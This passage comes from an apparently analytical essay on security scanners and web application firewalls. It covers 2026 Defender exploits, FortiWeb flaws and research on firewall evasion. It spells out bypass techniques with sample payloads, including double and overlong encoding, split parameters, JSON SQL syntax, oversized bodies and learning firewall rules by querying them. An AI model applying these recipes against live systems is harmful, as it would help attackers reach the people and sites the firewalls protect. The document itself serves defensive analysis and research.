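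The security company Cyderes notes that each of the three uses a different mechanism, so they may not all be race conditions like BlueHammer. The three still suggest that Microsoft's patches closed individual routes into the engine without removing whatever made them possible.

The table separates attacks from published exploits. A changelog on the MalwareTips forum, *New Update Security Intelligence Updates in Microsoft Defender (Threat Detection Changelog)*, lists fixes for a flaw in how Defender follows file links and for a denial-of-service flaw. These flaws match RedSun and UnDefend, but the changelog does not use those names.

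| Exploit | Effect | Evidence of attacks | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer (CVE-2026-33825) | SYSTEM privileges | Used in ransomware campaigns | April 2026 |
| RedSun | SYSTEM privileges | Tried in an intrusion, apparently without success | Probably engine 1.1.26040.8 |
| UnDefend | Blocks signature updates | Tried in an intrusion, apparently without success | Probably platform 4.18.26040.7 |
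| RoguePlanet (CVE-2026-50656) | Higher privileges | Published exploit | July 2026, engine 1.1.26060.3008 |
| ShieldBreak (CVE-2026-69414) | Higher privileges | Published exploit; Microsoft listed no attacks | 3 September 2026, engine 1.1.26080.3 |
| ShieldCrash | Reads files as SYSTEM, perhaps more | Published exploit | None confirmed as of September 2026 |

The last entry relies on SOCRadar, which in September found neither a separate CVE number for ShieldCrash nor a fix confirmed by Microsoft. Microsoft last revised its ShieldBreak record before ShieldCrash appeared.

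The changelog also lists a critical memory overflow in the engine, CVE-2026-45584, that could let an attacker run code remotely. Engine 1.1.26040.8 fixed it. Flaws like those Ormandy found in 2017 therefore still occur in Defender, although the exploits that drew attention in 2026 were of another kind. Defender's optional sandbox would not reliably stop the newer kind, because disinfection happens outside it.

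#### Whether to turn Defender off

Microsoft (2026) confirms that ShieldBreak does not work on computers where Defender is disabled, so in that narrow sense the scanner created the danger. Turning Defender off would still be a poor response for most people, because all these exploits need an attacker who can already run a program on the computer, and Defender stops many such programs before they start.

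The exploits show a gap in the earlier inequality, which counts losses from attacks that take over the scanner separately from losses from attacks that harm the target. Here the attacker has already reached the target by another route, such as a stolen password, and can then use a flaw in the scanner to control the whole machine. Without that flaw, the attacker might have been confined to one employee's files, so the scanner has increased L_t, the loss from an attack that it failed to stop.

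### Fortinet's FortiWeb firewall in 2025

In 2025, attackers broke into FortiWeb, a web application firewall, through the functions that administrators use to manage it, not the ones that inspect web requests.

In July 2025 Fortinet disclosed CVE-2025-25257, an SQL injection flaw in its web application firewall, FortiWeb. Anyone who could reach the management interface could exploit it without a password, and attacks began within days of the first public exploit. FortiWeb is designed partly to block SQL injection against the applications behind it, but its rules did not protect its own management code.

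The second flaw, CVE-2025-64446, let an attacker give the firewall administrative commands, again without a password. The attacker's request began with a permitted address and then used "../", which means "go up one folder", to reach an internal program. That program took the user's identity from a header in the request, so the attacker could claim to be an administrator. Intruders used this to create their own administrator accounts. Attacks had begun by early October, but Fortinet did not publish its warning until 14 November. It had already released a version with the fix, but without the warning customers had no particular reason to hurry with the update.

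Fortinet advised customers who could not update to turn off web access to the management interface, at least from the internet. An organisation can remove most of this risk that way without weakening inspection, because the firewall does not need to offer administrator logins to the public. The same advice would not work for a flaw in inspection itself, since a web application firewall has to accept requests from strangers.

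An intruder with administrator access can turn off the firewall's rules, letting every later attack past it. Depending on how the site handles encryption, the intruder may also be able to read visitors' traffic.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the attackers used | Access they needed | Privilege they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witty, 2004 | Parser for chat traffic | Ability to send one packet | Enough to overwrite any part of the disk |
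| Barracuda, 2022–23 | Unpacking of archives | Ability to send an email | The scanning account, then root on some devices |
| BlueHammer, 2026 | Clean-up and signature updates | A program already running on the computer | SYSTEM |
| RedSun, 2026 | Clean-up | A program already running on the computer | SYSTEM |
| FortiWeb, 2025 | Management functions | A connection to the management interface | Administrator of the firewall |

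The attacks on parsing and unpacking needed the least access. Anyone on the internet could send the packet or email, and the owner could not refuse it without giving up the scan. This was to be expected from the audits, where Ormandy's attacks on Sophos and Symantec also needed only an email.

The audits gave less warning of the other routes because most looked for parser flaws. A fuzzer that feeds damaged files to an engine will not detect that the engine relies on a file path after the path could have changed. Of the audit findings, Ormandy's discovery that Sophos's updater loaded code from a folder any user could change is the closest to the Defender exploits. Rewriting all of a vendor's parsers in a memory-safe language would have stopped Witty, but not the attacks that used Barracuda's flaw, the two Defender races or the two FortiWeb flaws.

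The attackers' aims also varied. Witty's author destroyed data for no apparent gain, the spies who broke into Barracuda's scanner wanted particular people's mail, and the criminals who used BlueHammer wanted money. Barracuda's scanner was an especially good target for the spies because the mail they wanted passed through it. Defender was useful to the criminals only because it was on the computer and ran as SYSTEM.

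### What incident reports miss

Witty was easy to notice because it flooded the internet with traffic and damaged the machines it infected. Shannon and Moore pointed out that an attacker could use the same kind of flaw to take over thousands of machines and leave little trace. The Barracuda attackers came close to doing this. Their campaign ran for more than seven months before Barracuda noticed it, and a more careful group might still be undetected.

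Intruders are also hard to find in a scanner, as Ormandy had noted of ESET's. Customers often cannot inspect an appliance's system directly. Rapid7 could not get a command line on a trial copy of Barracuda's software, and got one on the physical device only by exploiting the flaw.

Even a thorough investigation covers only part of a campaign. When Larsen and colleagues published their report, Mandiant had reviewed only a small share of the emails that carried the exploit. Huntress monitors only its own customers' computers. Microsoft lists a flaw as not exploited when it knows of no attack, and the entry may become outdated.

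Estimating how often a scanner is broken into requires knowing how many are in use and what share of the break-ins investigators found. Suppose investigators find 100 break-ins through one model of email gateway. If customers own 1,000 of them, one in ten was broken into. If they own a million, the rate is one in 10,000, and other risks may matter more to an organisation choosing a gateway. If investigators find only a tenth of the break-ins, both rates are ten times higher. The published accounts of Barracuda and Defender include neither the number in use nor the share of break-ins found. For Witty, CAIDA could estimate that the worm reached most of the vulnerable machines, but a worm that strikes a day after disclosure is not typical.

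Incident reports also leave out the attacks that security products stopped and the outages that these products caused without any attacker. Like the audits, the reports give no direct estimate of p_s, because nobody counts the malicious files and packets that a scanner handled safely. To estimate how many scanners have been compromised, investigators would need to examine a random sample, including scanners whose owners have no reason to suspect a break-in.

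## Encoding tricks against web application firewalls

The attackers who broke into FortiWeb went around its inspection, whereas a bypass passes through inspection undetected. The firewall logs a bypass as an ordinary request, so most of what people know about bypasses comes from demonstrations. In these, a researcher puts a firewall in front of an application with a known flaw and looks for a version of the attack that gets through.

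### Double encoding

Some characters have a special meaning in a web address or form. To send one as plain data, a browser writes a percent sign followed by the character's number in base 16. `%3C` stands for `<`, which opens a tag in a web page, and `%25` stands for the percent sign itself. An attacker can use the second code to hide the first:

1. The attacker wants to put `<script>` into a page, so that other visitors' browsers run the attacker's program. Encoding the brackets gives `%3Cscript%3E`.
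2. The attacker then encodes the percent signs as well and sends `%253Cscript%253E`.
3. The firewall decodes this once and gets `%3Cscript%3E`. It has a rule against `<script`, but the text contains no angle bracket, so the rule does not match.
4. The application also decodes the text once and gets `%3Cscript%3E`. Then another part of it, perhaps a library whose author did not know about the first decoding, decodes the text again and gets `<script>`.

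An application that decodes the same text more than once violates *RFC 3986*, the standard for web addresses, but people buy firewalls to protect applications that contain mistakes.

CERT Coordination Center's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) describes a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. IIS decoded the name of a requested file, checked whether the visitor could have it, and then decoded the name again. A visitor could write `..%252F`, which was `..%2F` during the check and became `../` afterwards, to leave the website's folders and run programs elsewhere on the server. IIS did both the checking and the decoding, so using the target's own parser does not prevent this attack if the check comes before the last decoding.

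An application that decodes only once is immune to double encoding, whatever firewall it has. The problem is harder to solve in the firewall. Decoding until no codes remain would catch the attack above, but it can change the meaning of legitimate input. Suppose a customer's password is `tea%3Cup`. The browser correctly sends it as `tea%253Cup`, and one decoding restores the password. A second decoding turns it into `tea<up`, which looks like the start of a tag. The string `%253Cu` can therefore be part of an attack on one site and part of a password on another.

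*Bug ID 430450*, opened in 2013 for a firewall made by F5, describes false alarms on input such as passwords. The firewall decoded a percent sign and then used it in a second round of decoding. F5 changed the firewall to check such input after the first round. That is correct for an application that decodes once, but this check alone would miss a doubly encoded attack.

Airlock's *Multiple decoding of parameters* describes a compromise in which the firewall, by default, decodes up to three times and checks the result of each pass. This catches the script above but could still raise an alarm at the password. The Core Rule Set had a rule that flagged any request with more than one layer of encoding. OWASP, the foundation behind the rules, moved it to an optional stricter setting for version 3 because it often caused false alarms. None of these measures prevents every encoding trick, since the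 right number of decodings depends on the application.

### Overlong Unicode in Microsoft's web server

IIS had already had a similar flaw in October 2000. It involved UTF-8, a way of storing text that uses one byte for common characters and two or more for others. In the two-byte form, the first byte begins with the bits 110 and the second with 10, which leaves 11 bits for the character's number. A slash is character 47, or 101111 in binary, and needs only one byte. But an attacker can add zeros in front to fill the 11 bits:

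- The padded number is 00000 101111.
- With the opening bits added, the two bytes are 11000000 and 10101111.
- In a web address, they appear as `%c0%af`.

This is an overlong form, meaning it uses more bytes than the character needs. The UTF-8 standard now forbids such forms, but a decoder that doesn't check for them extracts the number 47 and produces a slash.

IIS looked for `../` before it decoded these bytes. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000) explains that a request for `/scripts/../../../winnt/prog2.exe` would fail, but the same request with suitable Unicode codes would run the program. The program ran under the account that IIS used for anonymous visitors. Microsoft (2000) acknowledged that, by default, this account could run most operating system commands, though it did not have full control of the machine.

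Microsoft's patch made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid. Rejecting overlong forms stops every attack that relies on them and disrupts almost nothing, because legitimate software has no reason to produce them. Microsoft had released the patch in August for another flaw, but attackers still found many servers without it. By May 2001, CERT was describing the overlong-encoding flaw as widely exploited. The patch did not stop IIS from decoding file names twice, a separate flaw that researchers found seven months later.

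A third encoding caused trouble that September, this time for scanners. IIS accepted codes that began with `%u`, which few other products used. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple intrusion detection systems may be circumvented via %u encoding* (2001) reported that intrusion detection systems from Cisco, Enterasys and ISS, and the open-source Snort, could not decode them. The vendors fixed this particular gap by adding support for the encoding.

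ISS's BlackICE firewall could not yet decode `%u` either, but it raised an alarm because the address contained an invalid code. Flagging invalid codes also works against encodings that the scanner's programmers have never heard of, but it causes false alarms wherever legitimate software uses an unusual encoding.

### Repeated parameters

A request can contain the same parameter twice, and applications handle the duplicates differently. According to Bod, PHP keeps the last value, the Python framework Flask keeps the first, and Microsoft's ASP.NET joins the values with a comma. An attacker can use ASP.NET's joining to split an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

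Suppose a firewall blocks any value in which "select" follows "union", as in the ModSecurity example earlier. The attacker sends the parameter `id` twice:

1. The first value is `1 union /*`.
2. The second value is `*/ select password from users`.
3. The firewall checks each value separately. Neither contains both words, so this rule does not match.
4. ASP.NET joins them into `1 union /*,*/ select password from users`.
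5. The database treats everything between `/*` and `*/` as a comment. It ignores the comma, which would otherwise have spoiled the query, and returns the passwords.

Luca Carettoni and Stefano di Paola presented this kind of attack as HTTP parameter pollution on 14 May 2009. Minded Security's *Http Parameter Pollution a new web attack category* (2009) listed bypassing firewall rules among the attack's uses. In *HTTP Parameter Pollution*, Barnett (2009) thought the category was not completely new, but advised owners to find out how their applications handle repeated parameters. Researchers used the attack to bypass ModSecurity's core rules and an IBM firewall when the application behind them ran on ASP.NET.

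The firewall cannot determine from the request how the application will combine repeated parameters, just as the detection systems Ptacek and Newsham studied could not determine how a target would reassemble overlapping fragments. An operator who knows that the application joins the values can make the firewall join them before it applies its rules, which prevents this type of evasion for that application. Refusing every repeated parameter would prevent it for all applications, but would break forms in which a visitor ticks several boxes with the same name.

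The trick still worked some fifteen years later. For the 2023–24 thesis *Research, Testing, and Mitigation Solutions for Web Application Firewalls Evasion Techniques*, Andorno put ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set in front of Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. The firewall blocked an SQL injection until Andorno split it across repeated parameters. An extra countermeasure then blocked that version too.

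### Database syntax that firewalls did not recognise

A firewall can also split a request correctly but fail to interpret one of the pieces. In 2022 Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, found this flaw in products from five large vendors.

The researchers had been studying Cambium Networks software that manages wireless equipment. They found an SQL injection flaw (CVE-2022-1361) and used it to extract scrambled passwords, login sessions and access keys from a copy they ran themselves. When they tried a safe version of the attack on Cambium's cloud service, Amazon's firewall blocked it. They then built their own vulnerable application behind the same firewall and sent hundreds of requests to learn what the firewall would let through.

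According to Claroty's *{JS-ON*, some firewalls detect SQL injection by counting suspicious words, and others by trying to parse parts of the request as SQL. Both methods work only on SQL syntax that the firewall recognises. Databases had begun adding functions for JSON, a common data exchange format, as early as 2012, but many firewalls still did not recognise them.

Attackers often inject a condition that is always true, so that the database returns every record and not just the one requested. The traditional version is `'a'='a'`, which firewalls know well. In MySQL the attacker can write this instead:

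`1 OR JSON_EXTRACT('{"foo":1}','$.foo')=1`

The function looks up the value stored under "foo", which is 1, and the condition compares it with 1, so the condition evaluates to true. A firewall that doesn't recognise the function may not detect that the input is SQL.

Team82 got past firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, F5 and Imperva with little or no change to the attack. Check Point's product blocked it. The researchers also added the technique to sqlmap, a free tool that automates SQL injection, so that people could use it without understanding how it worked. All five vendors added JSON support.

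The Core Rule Set already caught the MySQL example at its second strictness level, or "paranoia level", but not at its default level. According to OWASP CRS's *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023), the developers added a default rule on 14 December 2022, six days after Team82 published. Running every site at the second level instead would cause more false positives, as OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* shows. At that level, a blogger who puts an HTML heading in a WordPress post sets off a rule against malicious scripts, although WordPress has its own safe list of permitted tags.

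These updates closed only one case, and databases will keep adding syntax. Old syntax can also hide an attack. In a public challenge that LevelBlue describes, testers extracted data from databases despite the Core Rule Set. One of them put `#foo*/*bar` and a line break between "union" and "select". MySQL treats everything from `#` to the end of the line as a comment, so it reads the two words as adjacent. But the string also contains `/*`, which opens a different kind of comment that never closes. A firewall that strips out such comments may discard everything after the `/*`, including "select". Removing comments, which exposed the attack in LevelBlue's earlier log, could therefore hide this one. The Core Rule Set's developers responded with a large update to their SQL rules.

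Cambium could prevent SQL injection in its own query by using a prepared statement, which sends the query and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then never interprets the text as SQL, whether or not it contains JSON syntax.

### Requests longer than the firewall inspects

Inspecting a long request takes time and memory, so many firewalls read only the beginning of the body, the part of a request that carries form data and files. Bod lists the limits for several products:

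| Firewall | Largest body it inspects |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud Armor | 8 KB, adjustable to 64 KB |
| Akamai | 8 to 32 KB |
| AWS | 8 to 64 KB, depending on the service |
| Cloudflare | 128 KB |
| F5 BIG-IP | 20 MB, adjustable |
| FortiWeb | 100 MB |

Suppose a firewall inspects only the first 8 KB of a request. An attacker sends a form with two fields, the first containing 9 KB of random letters and the second an undisguised SQL injection. The firewall inspects 8 KB of letters and passes the whole request to the application, which reads both fields. In effect, the firewall fails open on everything after the limit, much as ClamAV by default raises no alert when a file exceeds its size limit.

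Andorno's thesis shows that Akamai blocked a malicious script in a short request but missed it in a very long one. ModSecurity had a related weakness in Andorno's own tests, where it let an SQL injection through when the request had a very large number of parameters.

This trick fails if the firewall refuses every request longer than it can inspect, or if the application itself rejects or cuts off long requests. A firewall can refuse long requests to a login page or a search box with little disruption. But a site where people upload photographs has to accept them, and operators often raise the limit or switch off inspection for such pages.

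### Character sets in multipart requests

When a browser sends a form in several parts, each part can declare its own character set, the code that turns bytes into letters. In UTF-7, a little-used set, `<` becomes `+ADw-`. An attacker can therefore write a script without angle brackets and declare the part as UTF-7, hoping the application will convert it.

The Core Rule Set has a default rule against this, number 922110, which accepts only four common character sets. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026) explains why it did not work on requests with more than one part:

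1. The attacker sends two parts. The first declares UTF-7 and contains the script. The second declares UTF-8, a permitted set, and contains harmless text.
2. The rule goes through the parts and copies each declaration into the same storage place.
3. "UTF-8" overwrites "UTF-7".
4. Only then does the rule compare the stored value with its list. It finds UTF-8 and lets the request through.

The rule's developers had expected the comparison to run once for each part of the request, but ModSecurity runs it once, after the last part. The firewall had divided the request into the correct parts, so this was not a parsing discrepancy. The mistake had been in the rule from the start and affected every supported version of the rules, whichever firewall ran them.

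A researcher reported the flaw on 2 January 2026, and the project released the fix on 6 January. The new rules store each declaration under its own number and check them all. The developers searched their other rules for the same mistake, found none, and said they were adding an automatic check for it. They had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The project scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which probably overstates the danger to a typical site, because an attacker still needs a vulnerability in the application itself. Current browsers also don't support UTF-7, so the script in the example would run only if the application converted UTF-7 itself or the visitor used a very old browser.

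The fix fully corrected this mistake, but multipart requests have allowed bypasses for years. In 2009 Stefan Esser showed that PHP accepted single quotation marks in places where ModSecurity did not, so an attacker could make ModSecurity treat a form field as an uploaded file and apply different checks. Ristic (2012), in *ModSecurity and ModSecurity Core Rule Set Multipart Bypasses*, described another mismatch with PHP that let requests bypass the entire rule set. The two-marker trick in *WAFFLED* is a more recent example.

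### Whether firewalls buy time or delay repairs

These demonstrations show that firewalls can be bypassed, but they don't measure how often bypass attempts succeed. Team82 chose which products to test, and the five it bypassed have since changed. Researchers also rarely publish the attempts that a firewall blocked.

Finding a bypass by trial and error on a live site can also get an attacker noticed or blocked, as Bod points out. Skilled attackers can avoid this by experimenting on their own installation first, as Team82 did. Or they can look for the application's own internet address, perhaps in old records, and send requests straight to it. If the application accepts them, the firewall never inspects them, which violates Anderson's condition that the system must always invoke the check.

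Supporters of firewalls, including Andorno, say they stop attackers while developers work on a repair. Team82's experience supports this, because Amazon's firewall blocked a working attack on a real flaw until the researchers invented a new technique to get past it. Many attackers would have given up. Only data from real attacks can show how well virtual patches work against newly discovered flaws.

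The opposing view is that firewalls encourage owners to leave their applications unrepaired. Bod mocks owners who think a firewall makes their application's weaknesses irrelevant. Claroty notes that SQL injection is relatively simple to fix but still appears on lists of the most serious flaws, about two decades after firewalls were first used against it. Its persistence is weak evidence that firewalls are to blame, because programmers keep writing new applications with new flaws, and owners without firewalls neglect repairs too.

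The earlier inequality shows how much neglect would cancel the firewall's benefit. Suppose again that p_t, the chance that an attack harms the unprotected target, is 0.10, and that the firewall stops 60 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The chance of harm falls to 0.04. If the owner relies on the firewall and puts off repairs until p_t reaches 0.25, the chance of harm rises to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, the same as before the firewall was added. Any further neglect leaves the owner worse off than before, even if nobody ever takes over the firewall.

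An owner also cannot know how much time a firewall provides. Some databases had accepted JSON syntax for about ten years before Team82 published its technique, and the firewalls it tested would not have protected against anyone who had discovered the technique earlier.

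## Experiments on scanners and targets that read input differently

The demonstrations do not show how common parsing discrepancies are. Several groups have tested this by sending the same files or web requests to many scanners and targets.

### Changing everything except the attack

The largest of these experiments produced the web form with two boundary markers described earlier. Akhavani and colleagues put five firewalls (Amazon's, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare and ModSecurity) in front of small test applications. They built the applications with seven common web frameworks, the ready-made code on which programmers build websites. Their program then worked as follows:

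1. It wrote a valid request containing a simple attack, such as a script that displays a visitor's cookies. Preliminary tests had shown that the firewalls' standard rules blocked these attacks.
2. It altered the structure around the attack, for instance by removing a line break, damaging the name of a header or inserting a zero byte. It never altered the attack itself.
3. It sent the request through a firewall to an application.
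4. The application parsed whatever arrived and searched the resulting fields for the attack. The request counted as a bypass only if the attack was there, intact.

The last condition matters because most firewalls let through requests they cannot parse. Without it, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as bypasses, even though frameworks often reject such requests too. The form with two markers met the condition because the framework found the script that the firewall had missed. If the framework had used the same marker as the firewall, the request would have got through harmlessly.

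Akhavani and colleagues write that every bypass enables the attack to run, but their applications only parsed the text and compared it with the original, so the test did not include a real attack. An attacker would also need an application that uses the field unsafely.

Jana and Shmatikov applied a similar test to files in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012). They used VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many antivirus scanners, and got results from 36 of them. They counted an attack as successful if a scanner detected a simple virus in the original file but not in the altered one, and the program for that file type still extracted or loaded the virus from the altered file.

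For part of the search, a program changed one header field at a time in a clean file, usually by adding 1 to its value, and checked whether the target still accepted the file. If it did, the program made the same change to an infected file and sent that to the scanners. Checking with a clean file first avoided infecting a test machine at every attempt. The automated search and manual analysis together produced 45 attacks, and every scanner was vulnerable to several of them.

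*Break the Wall from Bottom* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 firewalls with 20 frameworks and found 311 bypasses. Some firewalls rewrite a request before forwarding it, which could undo a bypass, so the team recorded what each firewall forwarded and sent that version to the application. They could not examine the code of commercial firewalls, so they guided their search with open-source web parsers, favouring requests that made those parsers run code that earlier requests had not reached.

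### Where the two readings part

A scanner has to identify the type of its input before it can check the contents. In their slides, Wang and colleagues give the example of a firewall rule that allows only digits in a field. An attacker sends an SQL injection in that field, but changes the request's declared format from `application/json` to `application/x-whatever+json`. The firewall does not recognise the format and finds no fields to check, so no rule about the field's contents can prevent the attack. The application treats any format ending in "+json" as JSON and reads the injection.

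A request can also declare two formats. The firewall ModSecurity used the first declaration, and the Python framework Flask used the last. If the first is XML and the second an ordinary web form, the firewall parses `<!--&id=1'or(1=1)#&-->` as just an XML comment, while the application parses it as form data with an SQL injection in the `id` field.

Antivirus scanners can also misidentify file types. ClamAV compared the start of a file with a list of known byte patterns and stopped at the first match. A TAR archive begins with the name of the first file inside it, so Jana and Shmatikov named that file "[aliases].com". ClamAV then mistook the archive for a chat program's settings file, did not unpack it, and missed the test virus inside.

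Replacing the list with machine learning has not removed the problem. Google's Magika is a trained classifier that identifies a file's type so that other software can choose a suitable malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing a few bytes made the open-source version send malicious files in common formats such as PDF to the wrong detector. The classifier Google used in production also misidentified the altered files.

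Even when scanner and target agree on the format, they may disagree about where each part begins. A TAR archive stores files one after another, each behind a header that gives the file's length and a checksum. Jana and Shmatikov made an archive with a clean file followed by an infected one, and changed the first length so that it pointed into the middle of the second header:

- Most scanners ignored the checksum. They followed the false length, found no header where they expected one, and missed the infected file.
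- The tar program on Linux detected that the checksum was wrong. It printed a warning, searched for the next header and extracted the infected file.

Of the 36 scanners, 35 missed the virus because they ignored the checksum. The failed check made tar look for the next header, a step the scanners skipped. They therefore found less than a stricter parser would, although skipping a check would seem to let a parser accept more. Their programmers had a sensible reason to ignore the checksum, since a virus may well sit in an archive with a wrong one.

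Targets also differ in how they read the same file. Jana and Shmatikov made another archive whose header specified far more data than the file contained. GNU tar extracted the contents with a warning, but 7-Zip could not extract them.

The remaining discrepancies arise when one side supports a feature that the other lacks. Google Cloud Armor did not decode an old email encoding in which `=31` stands for the digit 1, but applications written in Go did. When an ordinary form was declared to use the UTF-7 character set, Azure's firewall ignored the declaration, but the Django framework applied it.

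Django's developers removed that behaviour in version 5.0, and the security teams for Go and PHP also acknowledged reports from Wang and colleagues. Developers can therefore fix a discrepancy in the target itself. Such a fix helps every site that installs it, whichever firewall the site uses, while a fix to one firewall leaves sites behind other firewalls exposed.

### What the numbers count

Akhavani and colleagues found 1,207 bypasses, of which 557 were in JSON, 351 in multipart forms and 299 in XML. The bypasses came from 373,670 requests, but dividing one number by the other does not give a success rate, because the count excludes successful requests that contained an unnecessary change. For example, if a zero byte in the boundary marker was enough on its own, the researchers did not count another request that also had an unusual capital letter.

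They counted each pair of firewall and framework separately, and two different characters inserted at the same place could count as two bypasses. They sorted the bypasses into 24 types, which is probably closer to the number of separate weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested different products and removed duplicates differently, so comparing their 311 cases with this total does not show which method found more.

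The abstract also wrongly lists Amazon's firewall among the five for which the researchers confirmed bypasses. In the body of the paper, they report none against Amazon's and use this as evidence that a firewall can avoid the problem by parsing correctly. The experiment therefore found bypasses in four of the five firewalls.

Amazon's firewall did much worse in a test by Ethiack, a company that sells automated security testing. Mendes (2025), in *Bypassing WAFs for Fun and JS Injection with Parameter Pollution*, tried to inject a script into an ASP.NET application behind 17 firewall configurations. JavaScript allows commas between expressions, so when ASP.NET joins the repeated parameters `1'`, `alert(1)` and `'2`, they can form a working script. The two harder attacks were more elaborate versions of this, built to work with or without the comma trick:

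| Attack | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Undisguised, in a single parameter | 3 of 17 |
| Split across three parameters, using semicolons | 9 of 17 |
| Split across three parameters, using a line break | 12 of 17 |

The three configurations that missed even the undisguised attack were all rule sets for Amazon's firewall, and all five Amazon rule sets missed both split attacks. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different kinds of requests. Akhavani and colleagues sent requests with damaged or unusual structure, while Mendes sent correctly formed requests whose parts became dangerous only after the application joined them. A firewall can handle the first kind well and the second poorly, so neither experiment gives an overall ranking.

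Five configurations blocked the hardest attack, but three of them were the same open-source firewall, open-appsec, at different settings, so only three products succeeded. Google Cloud Armor, another of the five, ran every rule at maximum sensitivity, while most competitors ran at their default settings. Mendes reports no test with legitimate requests, so a firewall that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

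Mendes then ran Ethiack's automated attack tool against the three products. It did not get past Google Cloud Armor, but it got past Azure's firewall with `test\\';alert(1);//`. In JavaScript, a backslash escapes the next character, so that it is read as plain text. The first backslash escapes the second, so the quotation mark ends the string and the attacker's code can run. Azure's firewall apparently treated the quotation mark as escaped.

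The tool took 30 seconds to get past open-appsec, a firewall that relies on machine learning. After the researchers trained the firewall to block scripts containing `alert`, the tool almost immediately succeeded with `confirm`. Mendes still concludes that machine learning protects better, but the evidence is weak because it rests largely on this one product, which the company's own tool quickly bypassed. Ethiack also reports that its scanning engine detected the flaw behind all 17 configurations without being blocked, but the engine's method is proprietary and the company has an obvious interest in the result.

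#### How many websites accept either format

Most web forms use a simpler format than multipart, but Akhavani and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of websites accept both. They therefore conclude that their multipart bypasses apply widely.

This figure seems to describe only about 35 sites. The researchers took the first 100 password-reset pages from a search of well-known sites and excluded about half, for example because the page was not in English or used a CAPTCHA. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites used the simpler format, and the researchers converted those sites' requests to multipart and compared the responses. If 32 of 35 sites accepted both formats, sampling error alone would leave the true share between about 78 and 97 per cent, and the sites were not a random sample.

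The comparison may also have miscounted some sites. The researchers entered email addresses that did not exist, so a site that gives the same vague reply to every reset request would seem to accept both formats even if it could not read one of them. Many sites plausibly do accept both, but 90 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

### Learning a firewall's rules by querying it

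Many firewall rules describe regular languages, so a machine with a finite number of states can apply them. An attacker can work out those states by observing which inputs the firewall blocks, then use them to guide the search for inputs that get through.

Suppose a rule blocks any text that contains `<a`, and the attacker does not know this:

1. The attacker sends `a`, which passes, and `<a`, which the firewall blocks. The same letter has led to different results, so the rule must be in a different state after `<` than at the start.
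2. The attacker sends `<<a`, and the firewall blocks it. The state after `<<` therefore looks the same as the state after `<`.
3. The attacker adds various characters after `<a`. The firewall blocks every version, so this is a third state, from which nothing leads back.

These three states describe the whole rule. Real rules are larger, and the standard method tries every character in every state. *Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) reduced the work by assuming that most characters have the same effect until a query shows otherwise. On 15 rules from ModSecurity and PHPIDS, another open-source firewall, this method needed about 15 times fewer queries on average. For one rule with 115 states, the number of test strings fell from about 1.15 million to 113,000.

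They also gave the program a grammar of attacks, a set of rules that generates attack strings. The program looks for an attack that its current model of the firewall would let through, and sends it. If the real firewall lets it through, the program has found a bypass. If the firewall blocks it, the model was wrong and the program corrects it. So even a blocked request is useful, whereas it would give an ordinary fuzzer little information.

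When no bypass existed, the program still recovered about 90 per cent of a rule's states on average, though only 9 per cent for one of the 15 rules. In that test the researchers used the rule itself as the grammar, which a real attacker could not do.

In a test on five working firewalls, the program found a valid SQL statement that passed each one. Four of them let through `open a`, but this runs a query that somebody has already prepared in the database, so an attacker could use it only in special circumstances. *Another Brick off The Wall*, the slides for a later talk by Argyros and Stais, contains stronger examples, such as `or exists (select 1)`, which can make a login check succeed without the right password. That statement passed PHPIDS, two other firewalls and the then-current Core Rule Set for ModSecurity.

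The method can also learn a model of the target. *SFADiff* (Argyros, Stais and colleagues, 2016) built one model of how a web browser handles scripts and another of how PHPIDS does, then searched for text on which the models gave different results. After about six minutes and four failed attempts, the program found `<p onclick=-a()></p>`. PHPIDS looked for a letter or digit directly after the equals sign, but browsers also run the script if a minus sign, exclamation mark or semicolon comes first. Comparing the models showed that these variants had the same cause, so adding one missing state to the firewall's rules would stop them all.

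This makes secrecy a weak defence for a scanner. Jana and Shmatikov reached the same conclusion after finding dozens of flaws in commercial scanners whose code they had never seen. Three of their attacks also evaded the scanner Gmail used, although they did not know which product it was.

### Enforcing the standard before the firewall

Most of these differences arise from input that breaks the standard or uses neglected parts of it. Normalization can remove them by rewriting the input, as it does with conflicting packet fragments. Firewalls already do some of this on their own copy of a request. PHPIDS, for example, converted every kind of quotation mark to a double one, so its rules only had to look for double quotation marks. Argyros and Stais found that another firewall, Expose, had copied the rules but not this step, so an attacker could get past a copied rule by using single quotation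 marks.

Akhavani and colleagues also built HTTP-Normalizer, which rewrites requests before they reach the firewall and the application. It parses each multipart form with a strict parser generated from the published standards, then writes a new request from the parser's output, which omits optional and outdated elements. A header such as `multipart/FoRm-dAtA; boundary="1234"` comes out in lower case and without the quotation marks. If the normalizer cannot parse a form, it rejects the request.

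The researchers tested the tool on 63 of their multipart bypasses, drawn from all 12 multipart types. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. This is a good result for multipart forms. According to the abstract, the tool stops every bypass in the paper, but 856 of the 1,207 (about 71 per cent) were in JSON or XML, which it does not yet handle.

They also did not search for new bypasses of the normalizer itself. They argued that the firewall would block any such request, because it would not be among the bypasses they had already found. This assumes that several hours of automatic testing had found every bypass, which is unlikely.

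#### The cost to irregular but legitimate traffic

A strict parser also rejects harmless requests from badly written software. Akhavani and colleagues checked that the normalizer accepted valid forms from the test collections of three software projects, but the risk lies with the invalid forms that applications accept every day. Nobody has published figures on how many of these a busy website receives. The researchers did not measure how much the normalizer slows a site down, and they acknowledge that firewall vendors have to consider compatibility and their customers' particular needs.

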